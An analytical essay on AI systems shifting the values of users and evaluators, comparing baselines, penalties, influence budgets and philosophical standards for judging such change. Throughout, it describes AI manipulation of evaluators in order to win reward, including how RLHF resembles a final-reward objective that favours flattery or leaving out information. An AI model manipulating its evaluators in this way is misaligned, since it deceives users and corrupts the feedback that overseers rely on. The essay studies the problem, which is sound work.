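The designer can estimate Z<sub>ā</sub> in three ways. A policy baseline simulates how the delicate state would develop under a trusted policy. A state baseline uses a rule about how the state usually changes. The simplest method freezes the state at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues point out that earlier proposals to freeze a model of a person's preferences use this third method. The starting-values rule is therefore a crude estimate of the no-AI baseline, and it works when values would have changed little without the AI.

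No experiment can directly measure these path-specific effects beyond a single step, because the calculation combines one action with the state of mind that would have followed another, and nobody can be in both situations. A designer therefore needs a simulation or further assumptions, as well as a way to observe the person's values.

Removing an incentive also doesn't stop values from changing. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated recommenders with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused it. The method makes a system safe only if unintended influence is mostly harmless, a property they call stability. They give the example of a user who is most interested in content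 that also happens to radicalize them. A recommender could serve that content simply by predicting the user's interests accurately.

### Penalizing shifts away from the baseline

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. A model trained on users' past choices simulates how their preferences would develop under the new system. Ideally, the comparison would be with a user who could see and process all the available content directly. Since nobody can observe such a user, the method approximates "natural" preferences with those a person would develop under random recommendations.

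Let *u*<sub>t</sub> be the user's preferences at time *t* and *x*<sub>t</sub> the item they choose, so that the item's value to them is *u*<sub>t</sub> · *x*<sub>t</sub>. The researchers measure a shift by how much more the chosen items are worth under the new preferences than under the natural ones. Their penalized objective then adds the same items' values under three sets of preferences:

*u*<sub>t</sub> · *x*<sub>t</sub> + ν<sub>1</sub>(*u*<sub>0</sub> · *x*<sub>t</sub>) + ν<sub>2</sub>(*u*<sub>t</sub><sup>natural</sup> · *x*<sub>t</sub>).

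Here *u*<sub>0</sub> stands for the user's initial preferences, and the designer chooses the weights ν<sub>1</sub> and ν<sub>2</sub>. The researchers weighted all three terms equally in their experiment. The simulated users became more predictable when their preferences moved toward certain points, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting preferences toward those points. The researchers compared short-sighted recommenders, which optimize immediate reward, with long-horizon ones.

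| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty achieved the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things they would not have valued before or under random recommendations. The penalty cut engagement by about 30 percent and raised the sum of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05. That improvement is unsurprising, since the penalized system had trained on that sum. A more encouraging result came from a system trained only on the learned model of users, which scored 15.52 when the researchers evaluated it with the true preferences. The study doesn't show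 how real people would respond, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting that rewards manipulation.

The penalty can also preserve the evaluator's verdict without preserving the values behind it. In the software example, a plain correction leaves the evaluator with a weight of 0.5 on speed, and they choose B. Under the current, starting and natural weights, B scores 6.0 + 6.4 + 6.0 = 18.4. Pushing the weight to 0.7 makes them choose A, which scores only 6.5 + 5.0 + 5.5 = 17.0. But if the system makes the evaluator care only about privacy, they still choose B, and the total rises to 8.0 + 6.4 + 6.0 = 20.4, because the objective still rewards satisfaction under the current weights.

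### Natural shifts and a ban on influence

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues defines two objectives of this kind in its dynamic-reward model, where people can move between reward functions. The natural-shifts objective maximizes the expected value of

U<sub>NS</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ<sub>t</sub> = θ | π<sub>noop</sub>) R<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>).

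The policy π<sub>noop</sub> always does nothing. At each step, the objective averages the evaluations of every version of the person who might have existed under inaction, weighting each evaluation by that version's probability. If the evaluator's weight on speed had an equal chance of staying at 0.4 or reaching 0.6, A would score (5.0 + 6.0)/2 = 5.5 and B would score (6.4 + 5.6)/2 = 6.0. B would therefore be chosen over A, even though one of the two possible evaluators prefers A.

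This helps Bob if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his natural state after one step, so the objective uses his natural ratings from then on. Over five steps, the best policy shows him conspiracy theories once, for a reward of 100, and then leaves him alone for four steps, for a reward of 10 each. The starting-values rule would have kept him influenced throughout. The improvement depends on Bob recovering by himself. If he wouldn't, the objective would keep using his ratings as a conspiracy theorist.

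Evaluating outcomes by the values a person would have had without the AI doesn't prevent the AI from influencing them. Without the AI, Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet, so the objective still favors pushing him into a life he comes to dislike. Carroll and colleagues also describe a recommender that can show either news or clickbait. Clickbait appeals to a trusting reader but leaves them disillusioned. A reader who saw only news would have stayed trusting, so clickbait is still scored by a trusting reader's tastes even as the real reader loses faith in the recommendations.

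The constrained objective bans influence instead. It maximizes the person's satisfaction at each moment, Σ R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>, but only over policies that satisfy

P(θ<sub>0</sub>, …, θ<sub>H−1</sub> | π) = P(θ<sub>0</sub>, …, θ<sub>H−1</sub> | π<sub>noop</sub>).

Every way θ could develop must be as likely as if the AI had done nothing. This constraint protects Derek and the trusting reader, but it makes inaction the only optimal policy in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Because θ includes beliefs as well as values, applying the constraint literally would even stop the system from correcting the evaluator's mistake about B's privacy.

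### An influence budget

A less strict rule allows some influence and limits the amount. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they look for ways to govern it. They compare a system's policy π with a baseline policy π<sub>0</sub> and measure the distance *d* between the average values that each would produce:

Δ(t) = *d*(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π₀</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>]).

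The system must keep Δ(t) at or below a limit δ<sub>max</sub> at every step, and the total, Σ<sub>t</sub> Δ(t), at or below a budget B. Their model represents beliefs separately, so correcting a factual error counts against the budget only if it also changes what the person values.

Suppose the evaluator's baseline stays at 0.5 and the system moves the weight to 0.55 and holds it there. The gap is 0.05 at every step, so a cumulative budget of 0.3 runs out after six steps, although the weight moved only once. The cumulative limit therefore restricts how long a change lasts as well as its size. Kanwal and Tran describe the per-step limit as a way to control speed, but their formula caps the size of the gap, so a system could move the weight all the way to the limit in its first conversation. To control speed, the rule would have to limit how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

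Averages can also hide large changes. If a system chose at random between pushing the evaluator to 0.3 and to 0.7, the average would be 0.5, and by this formula the system would have used none of its budget. The constrained objective would detect this change because it compares whole distributions.

Choosing the size of the budget is difficult because the same shift can change one evaluator's choice but not another's. With a limit of 0.05, an evaluator who starts at 0.5 still prefers B, by 5.8 to 5.75, but with a limit of 0.1, the system can make them prefer A. An evaluator who starts at 0.2 would choose B even after a shift of 0.3. Kanwal and Tran suggest that designers could instead measure how far the system changes a person's actions in a fixed situation. This would detect a reversed verdict, but it could miss a large change in values that hasn't yet affected that choice.

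### Letting every possible self object

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require a designer to choose one set of values. Under this rule, which they call ParetoUD, a policy π is acceptable only if

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every reachable θ,

where EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total reward according to one version of the person. Every version must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. The rule then excludes any acceptable policy that another one could improve on for some version without making it worse for any other. Influence is allowed if all the versions agree that the outcome is no worse.

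The requirement can rule out even a correction of fact. If the system does nothing, the mistaken evaluator chooses A. If it corrects the mistake, they choose B, which is better according to the evaluator with a weight of 0.4. But the system could also have persuaded them to adopt a weight of 0.7, and they would then prefer A. Because the system could have produced this version of the evaluator, the requirement forbids the correction. A more persuasive system can produce more versions, so there are more chances that one of them will prefer A. If the system could not raise the weight above 0.55, every version would prefer B and the requirement would allow the correction.

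Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may often be the only acceptable policy, as it is for Bob and for Diana on her couch. Kanwal and Tran therefore consider the rule close to trivial, since inaction always passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when nothing else passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. This is reasonable for a conspiracy recommender but less convincing for an assistant that could correct a mistake about privacy.

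The rule can also permit questionable influence. It allows the AI to make Charlie anxious about dehydration, even though he ends up less satisfied, because every version of him prefers that he drink more water. Their agreement about what he should drink doesn't settle whether it is good to make him more anxious.

### What counts as inaction

These methods all need a default, and it is rarely obvious what counts as doing nothing. A recommender, for example, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues used random recommendations as the default in their simulations. In the clickbait example, showing news counts as inaction, which its authors call a somewhat arbitrary choice. For an assistant that someone has asked for help, the default might be silence, a bare list of facts or a referral to a colleague. Each could lead the evaluator to different values.

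The problem gets harder when many AI systems influence the same person. Suppose two assistants each add 0.05 to the evaluator's weight on speed, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. If an overseer assesses each assistant by removing it and leaving the other in place, the baseline weight is 0.55, and B still wins at that weight. Each assistant stays within a limit of 0.05 even though the two together have reversed the verdict.

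An overseer could instead use a world without any AI as the baseline, but that world becomes harder to estimate as AI reaches the evaluator's colleagues, newspapers and schools. Tomašev and colleagues discuss feedback loops in which a system's recommendations contaminate its later training data and make its users more alike. A model trained on those users' choices would count some of the AI's past influence as natural development.

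Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend inaction as a useful reference point for theoretical analysis, and recommend more caution where inaction is hard to define. This advice is sensible for deciding when to worry, but an overseer can't use it to choose a baseline for a particular verdict.

### Why unaided development should count

A person's values never develop without outside influence. The evaluator's weight might have reached 0.6 because a software company ran an advertising campaign about speed. The no-AI baseline would then favor A, and an AI system that helped the evaluator resist the campaign would steer them away from the values they would have had without it. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence.

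The baseline is easier to defend as a rule about responsibility. One can hold that an AI system shouldn't earn rewards by changing the evaluator's values without believing that the evaluator's unaided values are good. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar comparison with judges, who may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. This supports removing the incentive to steer, but it gives weaker support for treating the baseline verdict as right. An overseer who thinks the advertising campaign misled the evaluator could refuse to reward further steering and still doubt that A is the better choice.

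Some people use an AI system because they want it to change them. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main benefit may be their influence on users. If a student would never have come to care about mathematics without an AI tutor, the natural-shifts objective scores the tutor's lessons using the preferences of someone who finds them dull, and the constrained objective rules out creating that interest at all.

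Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one instead. The baseline then includes the growth a teacher would normally encourage, and only the difference between the two tutors' effects counts as the AI's influence. But someone has to decide which human tutor to use for comparison. A teacher who inspires students and one who shames them into working could both lead a student to value mathematics more, and a baseline built on either would treat that teacher's effect as normal.

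## Letting the changed evaluator judge

Someone could also ask the student whether the lessons were worth having. A person who has come to love mathematics can answer, because they know both what it was like to find the subject dull and what it is like to enjoy it. If the values that count are the ones a person holds after the influence, the evaluator who now gives speed a weight of 0.7 should get design A, which they score at 6.5, compared with 5.2 for B.

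The changed evaluator is also the one who will have to use the software. The person who gave speed a weight of 0.4 is in the past, and the person who never dealt with the AI system is hypothetical. An overseer who delivers B anyway overrides the sincere preference of an adult with accurate beliefs, which looks paternalistic.

### What only experience can teach

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines a person with a single chance to become a vampire. All their friends have done it and love it, but say that no human can understand what it is like. The person therefore can't choose by imagining both lives and comparing them. Paul's real cases include deciding whether to have a first child and, for a deaf person with a life in the Deaf community, whether to get a cochlear implant.

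The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two changes that happen together in such cases. People learn what the experience is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and their core preferences or goals change. The first change gives their later values some authority, because the earlier ones were based on ignorance of the experience.

Paul doesn't conclude that the later self is right. The vampires' enthusiasm is suspect as advice because they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul says people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they will become.

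The argument therefore gives the reweighting explanation only limited support. An evaluator who worked with both designs for a month might learn what it is like to wait for slow software all day, but the AI system offered only testimony, in the form of stories about other people waiting. And if the evaluator already knew what waiting was like, the rise from 0.4 to 0.7 reflects no new knowledge.

### "As judged by themselves"

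Policymakers face a similar problem with nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets this standard as what the person would judge after the nudge if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and no irrational habits of thought. They would make that judgment using their later values.

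The standard works well when the person's earlier and later values agree. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes Ted, a smoker who wishes he could quit. Graphic images on cigarette packets upset him so much that he quits, and he is glad he did. The images therefore meet the standard whether we judge them by his earlier values or his later ones. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70 percent said they had some problem with self-control, so cases like Ted's may be common.

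Mary's case is harder. Her employer enrolls her by default in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she prefers it. If the default were an expensive plan with better coverage, she would prefer that one. She had no preference beforehand, so she will approve of whichever default her employer picks. Sunstein concedes that the standard gives no basis for choosing between the two plans. He suggests looking directly at her welfare, or finding out what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. For an AI system, the second suggestion would mean estimating a no-AI baseline from other people's choices.

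Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend this conclusion to transformative choices, where people might be happy either way. They think facts about welfare may settle the matter, despite serious questions about whether anyone can compare the two lives. Pettigrew reads a 2019 paper by the same pair as raising a problem for the standard, while Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, read it as defending the standard and accepting any nudge that people assent to afterward. The 2025 article fits Pettigrew's reading better.

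Fabian and Dold object that approval after the fact can license manipulation. One of their examples is a proposal to give cafeteria customers smaller plates, on the theory that large plates trick people into taking too much food. Customers were just as satisfied with the small plates. But plate size also signals how much it is normal to eat, so the small plates may have introduced a bias instead of removing one, and the customers' satisfaction doesn't show which happened.

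### Influence that produces its own approval

The two software designs raise the same difficulty as Mary's health plans. The evaluator is content with B after the correction alone and with A after the reweighting, so if asked afterward, they will endorse whichever explanation the system gave.

The standard rules some things out. Suppose the system delivers A but raises the weight on speed only to 0.5. The evaluator then scores A at 5.5 and B at 6.0, and wishes they had B. The system would pass the test at 0.7, so it can correct its failure by persuading the evaluator more thoroughly. Sunstein defends the standard as a constraint, since a cafeteria that nudges a customer toward salad violates it if the customer dislikes the salad. This is a real limit on a cafeteria, but a much weaker one on a system that can also change what the customer likes.

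Later approval can be a bad guide even when nobody is manipulating anyone. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, adapts a case from Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there is no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and would not swap them for another. She would sincerely be glad she hadn't waited, but that is a poor reason not to wait.

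### Final reward and real-time reward

Carroll and colleagues define two objectives that use values the AI system may have changed. The final-reward objective judges everything that happened by the person's values at the end:

U<sub>FR</sub> = Σ R<sub>θ<sub>H</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>).

The real-time objective judges each step by the values the person holds at that step:

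U<sub>RT</sub> = Σ R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>).

Both sums run from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1. People often understand events better in hindsight, which favors final reward, but using real-time reward respects the person living through each moment.

If Bob starts in his natural state, with the same ratings as before, the first dose of conspiracy theories gets −100, every later dose gets 100, and each step of being left alone gets 10. Over *H* steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1) in real-time reward, and inaction earns 10*H*. Under final reward, influenced Bob also re-rates the first dose at 100, so constant influence earns 100*H*.

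| Steps | Leaving Bob alone (either objective) | Constant influence, real-time reward | Constant influence, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 | 500 |

Real-time reward favors influence when there are three or more steps. Final reward favors it even with only one step, because the sum leaves out Bob's original objection. Carroll and colleagues call final reward a "carte blanche" for influence.

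Real-time reward counts the evaluator's original objection, but later gains can outweigh it over a long enough period. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. Influence is optimal over any sufficiently long period if the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it. Suppose an assistant delivers the evaluator's preferred design on a long series of similar tasks. It earns 6.4 per task if the evaluator gives speed a weight of 0.4, and 8 if it persuades the evaluator to care only about speed. Even if the persuasion annoys the evaluator enough to reduce the reward by 10 points once, the assistant is ahead after seven tasks.

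Training systems to plan only a step or two ahead would protect Bob under real-time reward, but it would cause other problems. For example, a short-sighted recommender will show clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

### How closely human feedback resembles final reward

Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF resembles final reward, because annotators judge answers after reading them, when the answers may already have influenced them. Training might therefore lead a model to win annotators over by any available means, such as flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information.

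The timing matches, but comparing two answers differs from the formal objective. Final reward scores each course of action by the values of the person it would produce. An annotator reads both answers before choosing, and so judges both in the same state of mind. Suppose one answer recommends design A with moving stories about slow software, and the other recommends B with plain facts. If the stories make the annotator give more weight to speed, they help the first answer win. But they would help a rival answer that recommended A without stories just as much, so the storytelling gains less of an advantage than it would under final reward.

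The annotator is also usually a different person from the user. Training teaches the model what wins over annotators, which may or may not change what users care about. A user's thumbs-up at the end of a long conversation is closer to final reward, because the system has been influencing the person who gives the rating.

Carroll and colleagues describe the match between RLHF and the final-reward objective as approximate, and they also compare RLHF methods to other objectives. RLHF can resemble a myopic objective because each answer is rewarded immediately, while training on long conversations against a fixed reward model is closer to the initial-reward objective. The comparison with final reward is therefore good evidence that a system can influence its evaluators when they give feedback after the interaction. It is weaker evidence that training pushes systems to change evaluators' values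 in particular, since flattery and missing information can also raise ratings by affecting annotators' emotions and beliefs.

### Giving each self a share

Requiring approval both before and after the influence isn't enough to fix the problem, as Pettigrew shows with two cases about adopting a child. In each case, someone without children values both possible lives, and adopting would change those values.

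| Case and time | Value of child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

In the Unhappy Parent case, the person prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge toward adoption passes the repaired test. But the nudge moves them from a life they would have continued to value at 120 to one they value at 12.

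Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a collection of past, present and future selves. The present self chooses for all of them, much as a government chooses for citizens who disagree. For each possible life, the chooser multiplies the value each self in that life places on it by that self's weight, then adds the results. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self one-quarter, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 to Happy Parent, against 12 for staying child-free. For Unhappy Parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120. Under Pettigrew's test, a nudge is legitimate only if these combined values favor it both before and after, so the test allows the first nudge and forbids the second.

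Averaging the old and new values can also settle which design to give an evaluator whose weights have already changed. With equal shares, speed gets a weight of ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.55, and B wins narrowly, by 5.80 to 5.75. A small change in the shares reverses this verdict. If the earlier self's share is *p*, the weight on speed is 0.7 − 0.3*p*, which rises above the flip point of 5/9 when *p* falls below about 0.48.

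The method also applies to the influence itself, by comparing whole histories. If the system only corrects the mistake, the evaluator gets B and values it at 6.4 both before and after. If the system also reweights, the evaluator gets A, which the earlier self values at 5.0 and the later self at 6.5. With equal shares, A averages 5.75, which is less than 6.4, so the reweighting is illegitimate. It would be legitimate only if the earlier self's share were below about 7 percent.

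But if the system makes the evaluator care only about speed, the later self values A at 8, equal shares give 6.5, and the method permits the influence. The method thus forbids a moderate push but permits an extreme one, because an evaluator who cares only about speed is more satisfied and so adds more to the sum. The verdict in Happy Parent depends on intensity in the same way. The future self's 128 is so large that any share above one-thirtieth favors adoption. Whether such numbers can be compared between selves is disputed, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to the question.

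### Shares for a self that the AI created

Pettigrew suggests that the chooser should give every self some share, unless that self's values are morally abhorrent. He adds that a past self who made sacrifices may deserve a larger share, and so may a future self whom the decision will affect heavily. The chooser may also give less to selves they don't identify with, but doesn't have to.

Few of these considerations would reduce a self's share because an AI system created it. Caring a lot about speed isn't abhorrent, and the changed evaluator is the one who will live with the software, which is a reason to increase their share. Giving every distinct self an equal share would be easy to exploit. A system could move the weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.65 and later to 0.7, creating two new selves to outvote the original. The average of the three weights is about 0.58, so A wins.

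An overseer could give the AI-created self no share in the judgment, but that would again mean judging by the evaluator's starting values, which risks locking them in. Giving that self a reduced share would require explaining what was wrong with the process that produced its new values.

The evaluator could instead set the shares before the system explains anything. Someone who expects to learn from the explanation might give their later self most of the say, while someone wary of persuasion might give it very little. Some people want their values to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness, would like to value it slightly less, and is wondering whether to spend more time with a friend who is better at being frivolous. An AI system that helped Giang value seriousness less would be carrying out his own plan.

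Most people have never decided how much say their future selves should have. For them, Pettigrew would permit a nudge only with strong evidence that, if they had considered the question, they would have divided that say in a way that favors the nudge. The evidence would probably come from similar people who have thought about it. If an AI system does the nudging, those people would need to have thought about it without the system's help, because otherwise the evidence would reflect the same influence it is being used to judge.

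### Endorsement after full disclosure

The overseer could also count the evaluator's approval only if they still give it after learning how the change came about. This might mean telling them that the system was rewarded for their approval, and that it chose the stories about slow software because they were likely to shift priorities. The overseer should add that a plain correction would have left them equally content with B. Some evaluators would go back to 0.4. Others would say that the stories were true and that they're glad they heard them.

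Disclosure works best against influence that depends on concealment. Pettigrew points out that a person can be glad of a choice and still resent being steered into it, so the overseer should also ask whether they are glad of the influence, not just the result.

Even so, the person answering has the new values. Bob, as a conspiracy theorist, might treat the disclosure as part of the conspiracy. Sunstein worries about this kind of approval and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother. Winston's captors had explained what they were doing to him as they did it, so he would have learned very little from disclosure.

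Pettigrew reaches a similar result with a less sinister example. On a view he draws from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, people are autonomous if they endorse their ends after reflecting on how they acquired them. Suppose Happy Parent had never decided how much say each self should have, and would have favored staying child-free if given the chance to decide. The government nudges them into adopting anyway. As a parent, they can know all this and still endorse what they now care about, so the nudge meets this standard of autonomy. Pettigrew still thinks it is wrong, because a government shouldn't use its power to shape what its citizens want, any more than it should put party propaganda in schools. He suggests the objection may extend to any actor with very significant power over a person's life. If so, it could apply to a company whose assistant advises millions of people, however many of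 them would approve of the result.

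## Judging how the values changed

Pettigrew objects to how the government changed its citizens, whatever they came to want. An overseer could judge AI persuasion the same way, and count the evaluator's new weight of 0.7 on speed if the evaluator reached it by an acceptable process. The overseer would not favor the old weight of 0.4 just because it came first, or the new one just because the evaluator holds it now. The overseer could then disregard Bob's taste for conspiracy theories because of how he acquired it. If a student learned to love mathematics from a good tutor, the overseer would count her new values, even if she would never have acquired them without the tutor.

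### The value change problem

Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online posts, that AI developers must make sure their systems neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes.

Ammann starts from the premise that human values are malleable: they shift over people's lives and are often uncertain or unfinished. Experiences such as parenthood can transform them, and people also work at acquiring values they don't yet have, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. A reader of the posts replied that a person's real final values should never change, and that apparent changes are changes in instrumental values. But the reader conceded that actual people aren't coherent enough to have fixed final values. That concession is enough for Ammann's argument, because actual people judge AI systems.

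Ammann next argues that some value changes are legitimate and others aren't. She judges legitimacy by how the change happened, much as a political philosopher might call a law legitimate because of how a parliament passed it. She doesn't ask whether the new values are better, because the standard for judging that changes along with the values.

Her remaining premise is that AI systems can affect how people's values develop. They influence what information people see, and they can tilt their reflection toward some conclusions. In the workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she adds that this capacity is growing. If all three premises hold, a developer can't solve the problem by treating values as fixed or by banning every influence on them.

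### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann supports the second premise with examples. Daniel dozes through a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system shows them many videos about its joys, and within weeks they are obsessed.

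All three end up with the same new value, so the merits of jazz can't explain why Elsa's case is disturbing. Ammann points to self-determination, meaning how far a person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her ability to leave. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody coerced them, but they weren't pursuing anything either. The platform's commercial interests helped determine what they saw, and compulsive viewing may have made it harder to step back.

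An overseer can apply this criterion by checking whether the evaluator asked for the stories about slow software, and whether they could skip them or ask for the case against. The evaluator's own contentment is weaker evidence. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for humanlike AI, separates the accuracy of a person's beliefs from the authorship of their decisions, and points out that someone who has gradually handed their judgment over to a system may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement.

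Requiring self-determination may be too strict, however. One commenter on Ammann's posts observed that people absorb the values of every new social group they join, usually without planning to, and that this is generally fine. Someone who moves to a city where everyone is in a hurry may come to care more about speed without deciding to. If that change is acceptable, a change in values can be legitimate even when the person didn't actively direct it.

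### People who knowingly bind a later self

The same commenter raised a harder objection, using an imaginary pill that pays a person a million dollars to take but makes them 1 percent more like a mass murderer. Each pill also weakens their resistance to the next, so someone who takes one risks taking many. They might therefore sign a legal agreement that restricts what their later self can do. The later self may object to it, although the earlier self signed it deliberately and with full knowledge. The commenter didn't know whether to call the result legitimate.

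The case is difficult because it separates self-determination from the power to change course, which Ammann's criterion combines. The person chose the whole arrangement, so it is self-determined, but the agreement works by taking away the later self's power to change course. Without the agreement, the later self could use that power only to become a murderer.

Another commenter compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway would be dangerous. A change that nobody can interrupt might still be acceptable if the person endorses it now and would still endorse it after learning and thinking much more. Ammann saw the appeal of this example but doubted that a person has a single, coherent better-informed self, or that anyone could know what it would accept. She also admitted that her criterion rules out some good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that magically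 made everyone peaceful, unless the process somehow preserved people's ability to back out. She thinks this drawback is worth accepting because abandoning legitimacy could lead to much worse outcomes.

A person's earlier and current choices can also conflict in ordinary life, and both are exercises of self-determination. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He supports a choice she made freely while interfering with the one she is making now. An evaluator could ask an AI system for similar help by saying, "I worry too much about privacy, so keep pushing me to care less, even if I complain." If they complain a week later, the system can't use the self-determination criterion to decide whether to keep pushing or stop. Ammann calls the criterion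 a starting point and says that self-determination alone doesn't settle every case.

### Causing bad changes and blocking good ones

Ammann describes two ways AI could do harm. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* covers one of them, in which AI systems influence the people whose behavior they predict. A system can predict a person better by learning more about them or by making them easier to predict. A company whose recommender reaches many people can make them more predictable on a large scale, and predictable customers are profitable. Ammann imagines an AI assistant that improves its performance by narrowing its user's tastes until the user always asks for a burger and fries. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the user loses an interest in new food that they might have valued.

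A researcher who helped develop the 2022 penalty on induced preference shifts disputed part of this account in a comment. The researcher argued that many recommenders optimize only for the next click, and that the clickbait they select may make users less predictable later. When such systems make people's tastes more alike, the effect may be accidental. The researcher worried more about systems that plan many steps ahead, even when their designers mean well, because nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate. The comment suggested using a no-AI baseline to ground legitimacy.

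Ammann largely agreed, and said that the pressure toward predictability comes from prediction combined with commercial incentives. Her view still has a practical weakness. A developer can write a no-AI baseline into a training objective, at least approximately, but nobody has done the same for self-determination. A developer who uses the baseline instead loses the main advantage of judging the process, which is being able to approve of a good change that only the AI system made possible.

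The other harm is preventing legitimate change. Ammann thinks this is wrong for much the same reason it would be wrong for a society to stop its members from pursuing new ways of life. She also borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

Her mechanism is "value collapse", an idea she takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. People notice what they value. When they turn a value into an explicit measure, such as a grade point average, they pay more attention to what it includes and less to everything else, such as curiosity or wisdom, so they have fewer chances to discover that the measure left something out. AI can make this worse by applying the measure more thoroughly. A manager reading job applications might come across an unusual candidate and realize that the company needs something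 it never listed. An AI system that screens applications by the listed criteria would reject that candidate before the manager saw the application.

When an overseer records an evaluator's starting weights, the record may also omit things the evaluator would value but hasn't considered. A record of 0.4 for speed and 0.6 for privacy, for example, has no entry for how easily a blind person could use the software. A system that optimizes for this record may never produce a design that would make the evaluator notice the omission, so it can keep their values narrow without trying to persuade them of anything.

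### Standards for beliefs, desires and emotions

Self-determination is about how much control the evaluator has, whereas Noggle's theory of manipulation is about the direction in which someone tries to move them. He holds that manipulating a person means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for each.

Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should match what the person believes they have most reason to do. In a story Noggle repeats about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, students paid attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They gave him a desire to move without giving him a reason to. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Jack violates this standard when he reminds Jill of possible layoffs at her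 job to make her too anxious to resist his holiday plans. The reminder is accurate but irrelevant to whose family they should visit.

Only one of these standards is about truth, so Noggle's theory covers changes that an accuracy test misses. The true stories about slow software may make speed seem more important than it is, or cause more frustration than a few seconds' delay warrants.

Under this theory, an appeal to emotion isn't always manipulative. Noggle uses the term "non-rational counselling" for cases such as vividly describing starving children so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight. The same technique becomes manipulation if the speaker is trying to move the listener away from the relevant standards rather than toward them.

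### Whose standards apply

The verdict on the reweighting explanation can therefore depend on which standards are used. Noggle considers objective standards, the target's own standards and the influencer's view of what is ideal for the target. By the standards the evaluator held beforehand, speed deserved a weight of 0.4, so any push to 0.7 leads them astray. This gives much the same result as the starting-values rule. By the influencer's standards, the same push is counseling if the influencer sincerely thinks 0.7 is right. Objective standards would settle the matter only if someone knew how much weight speed deserves.

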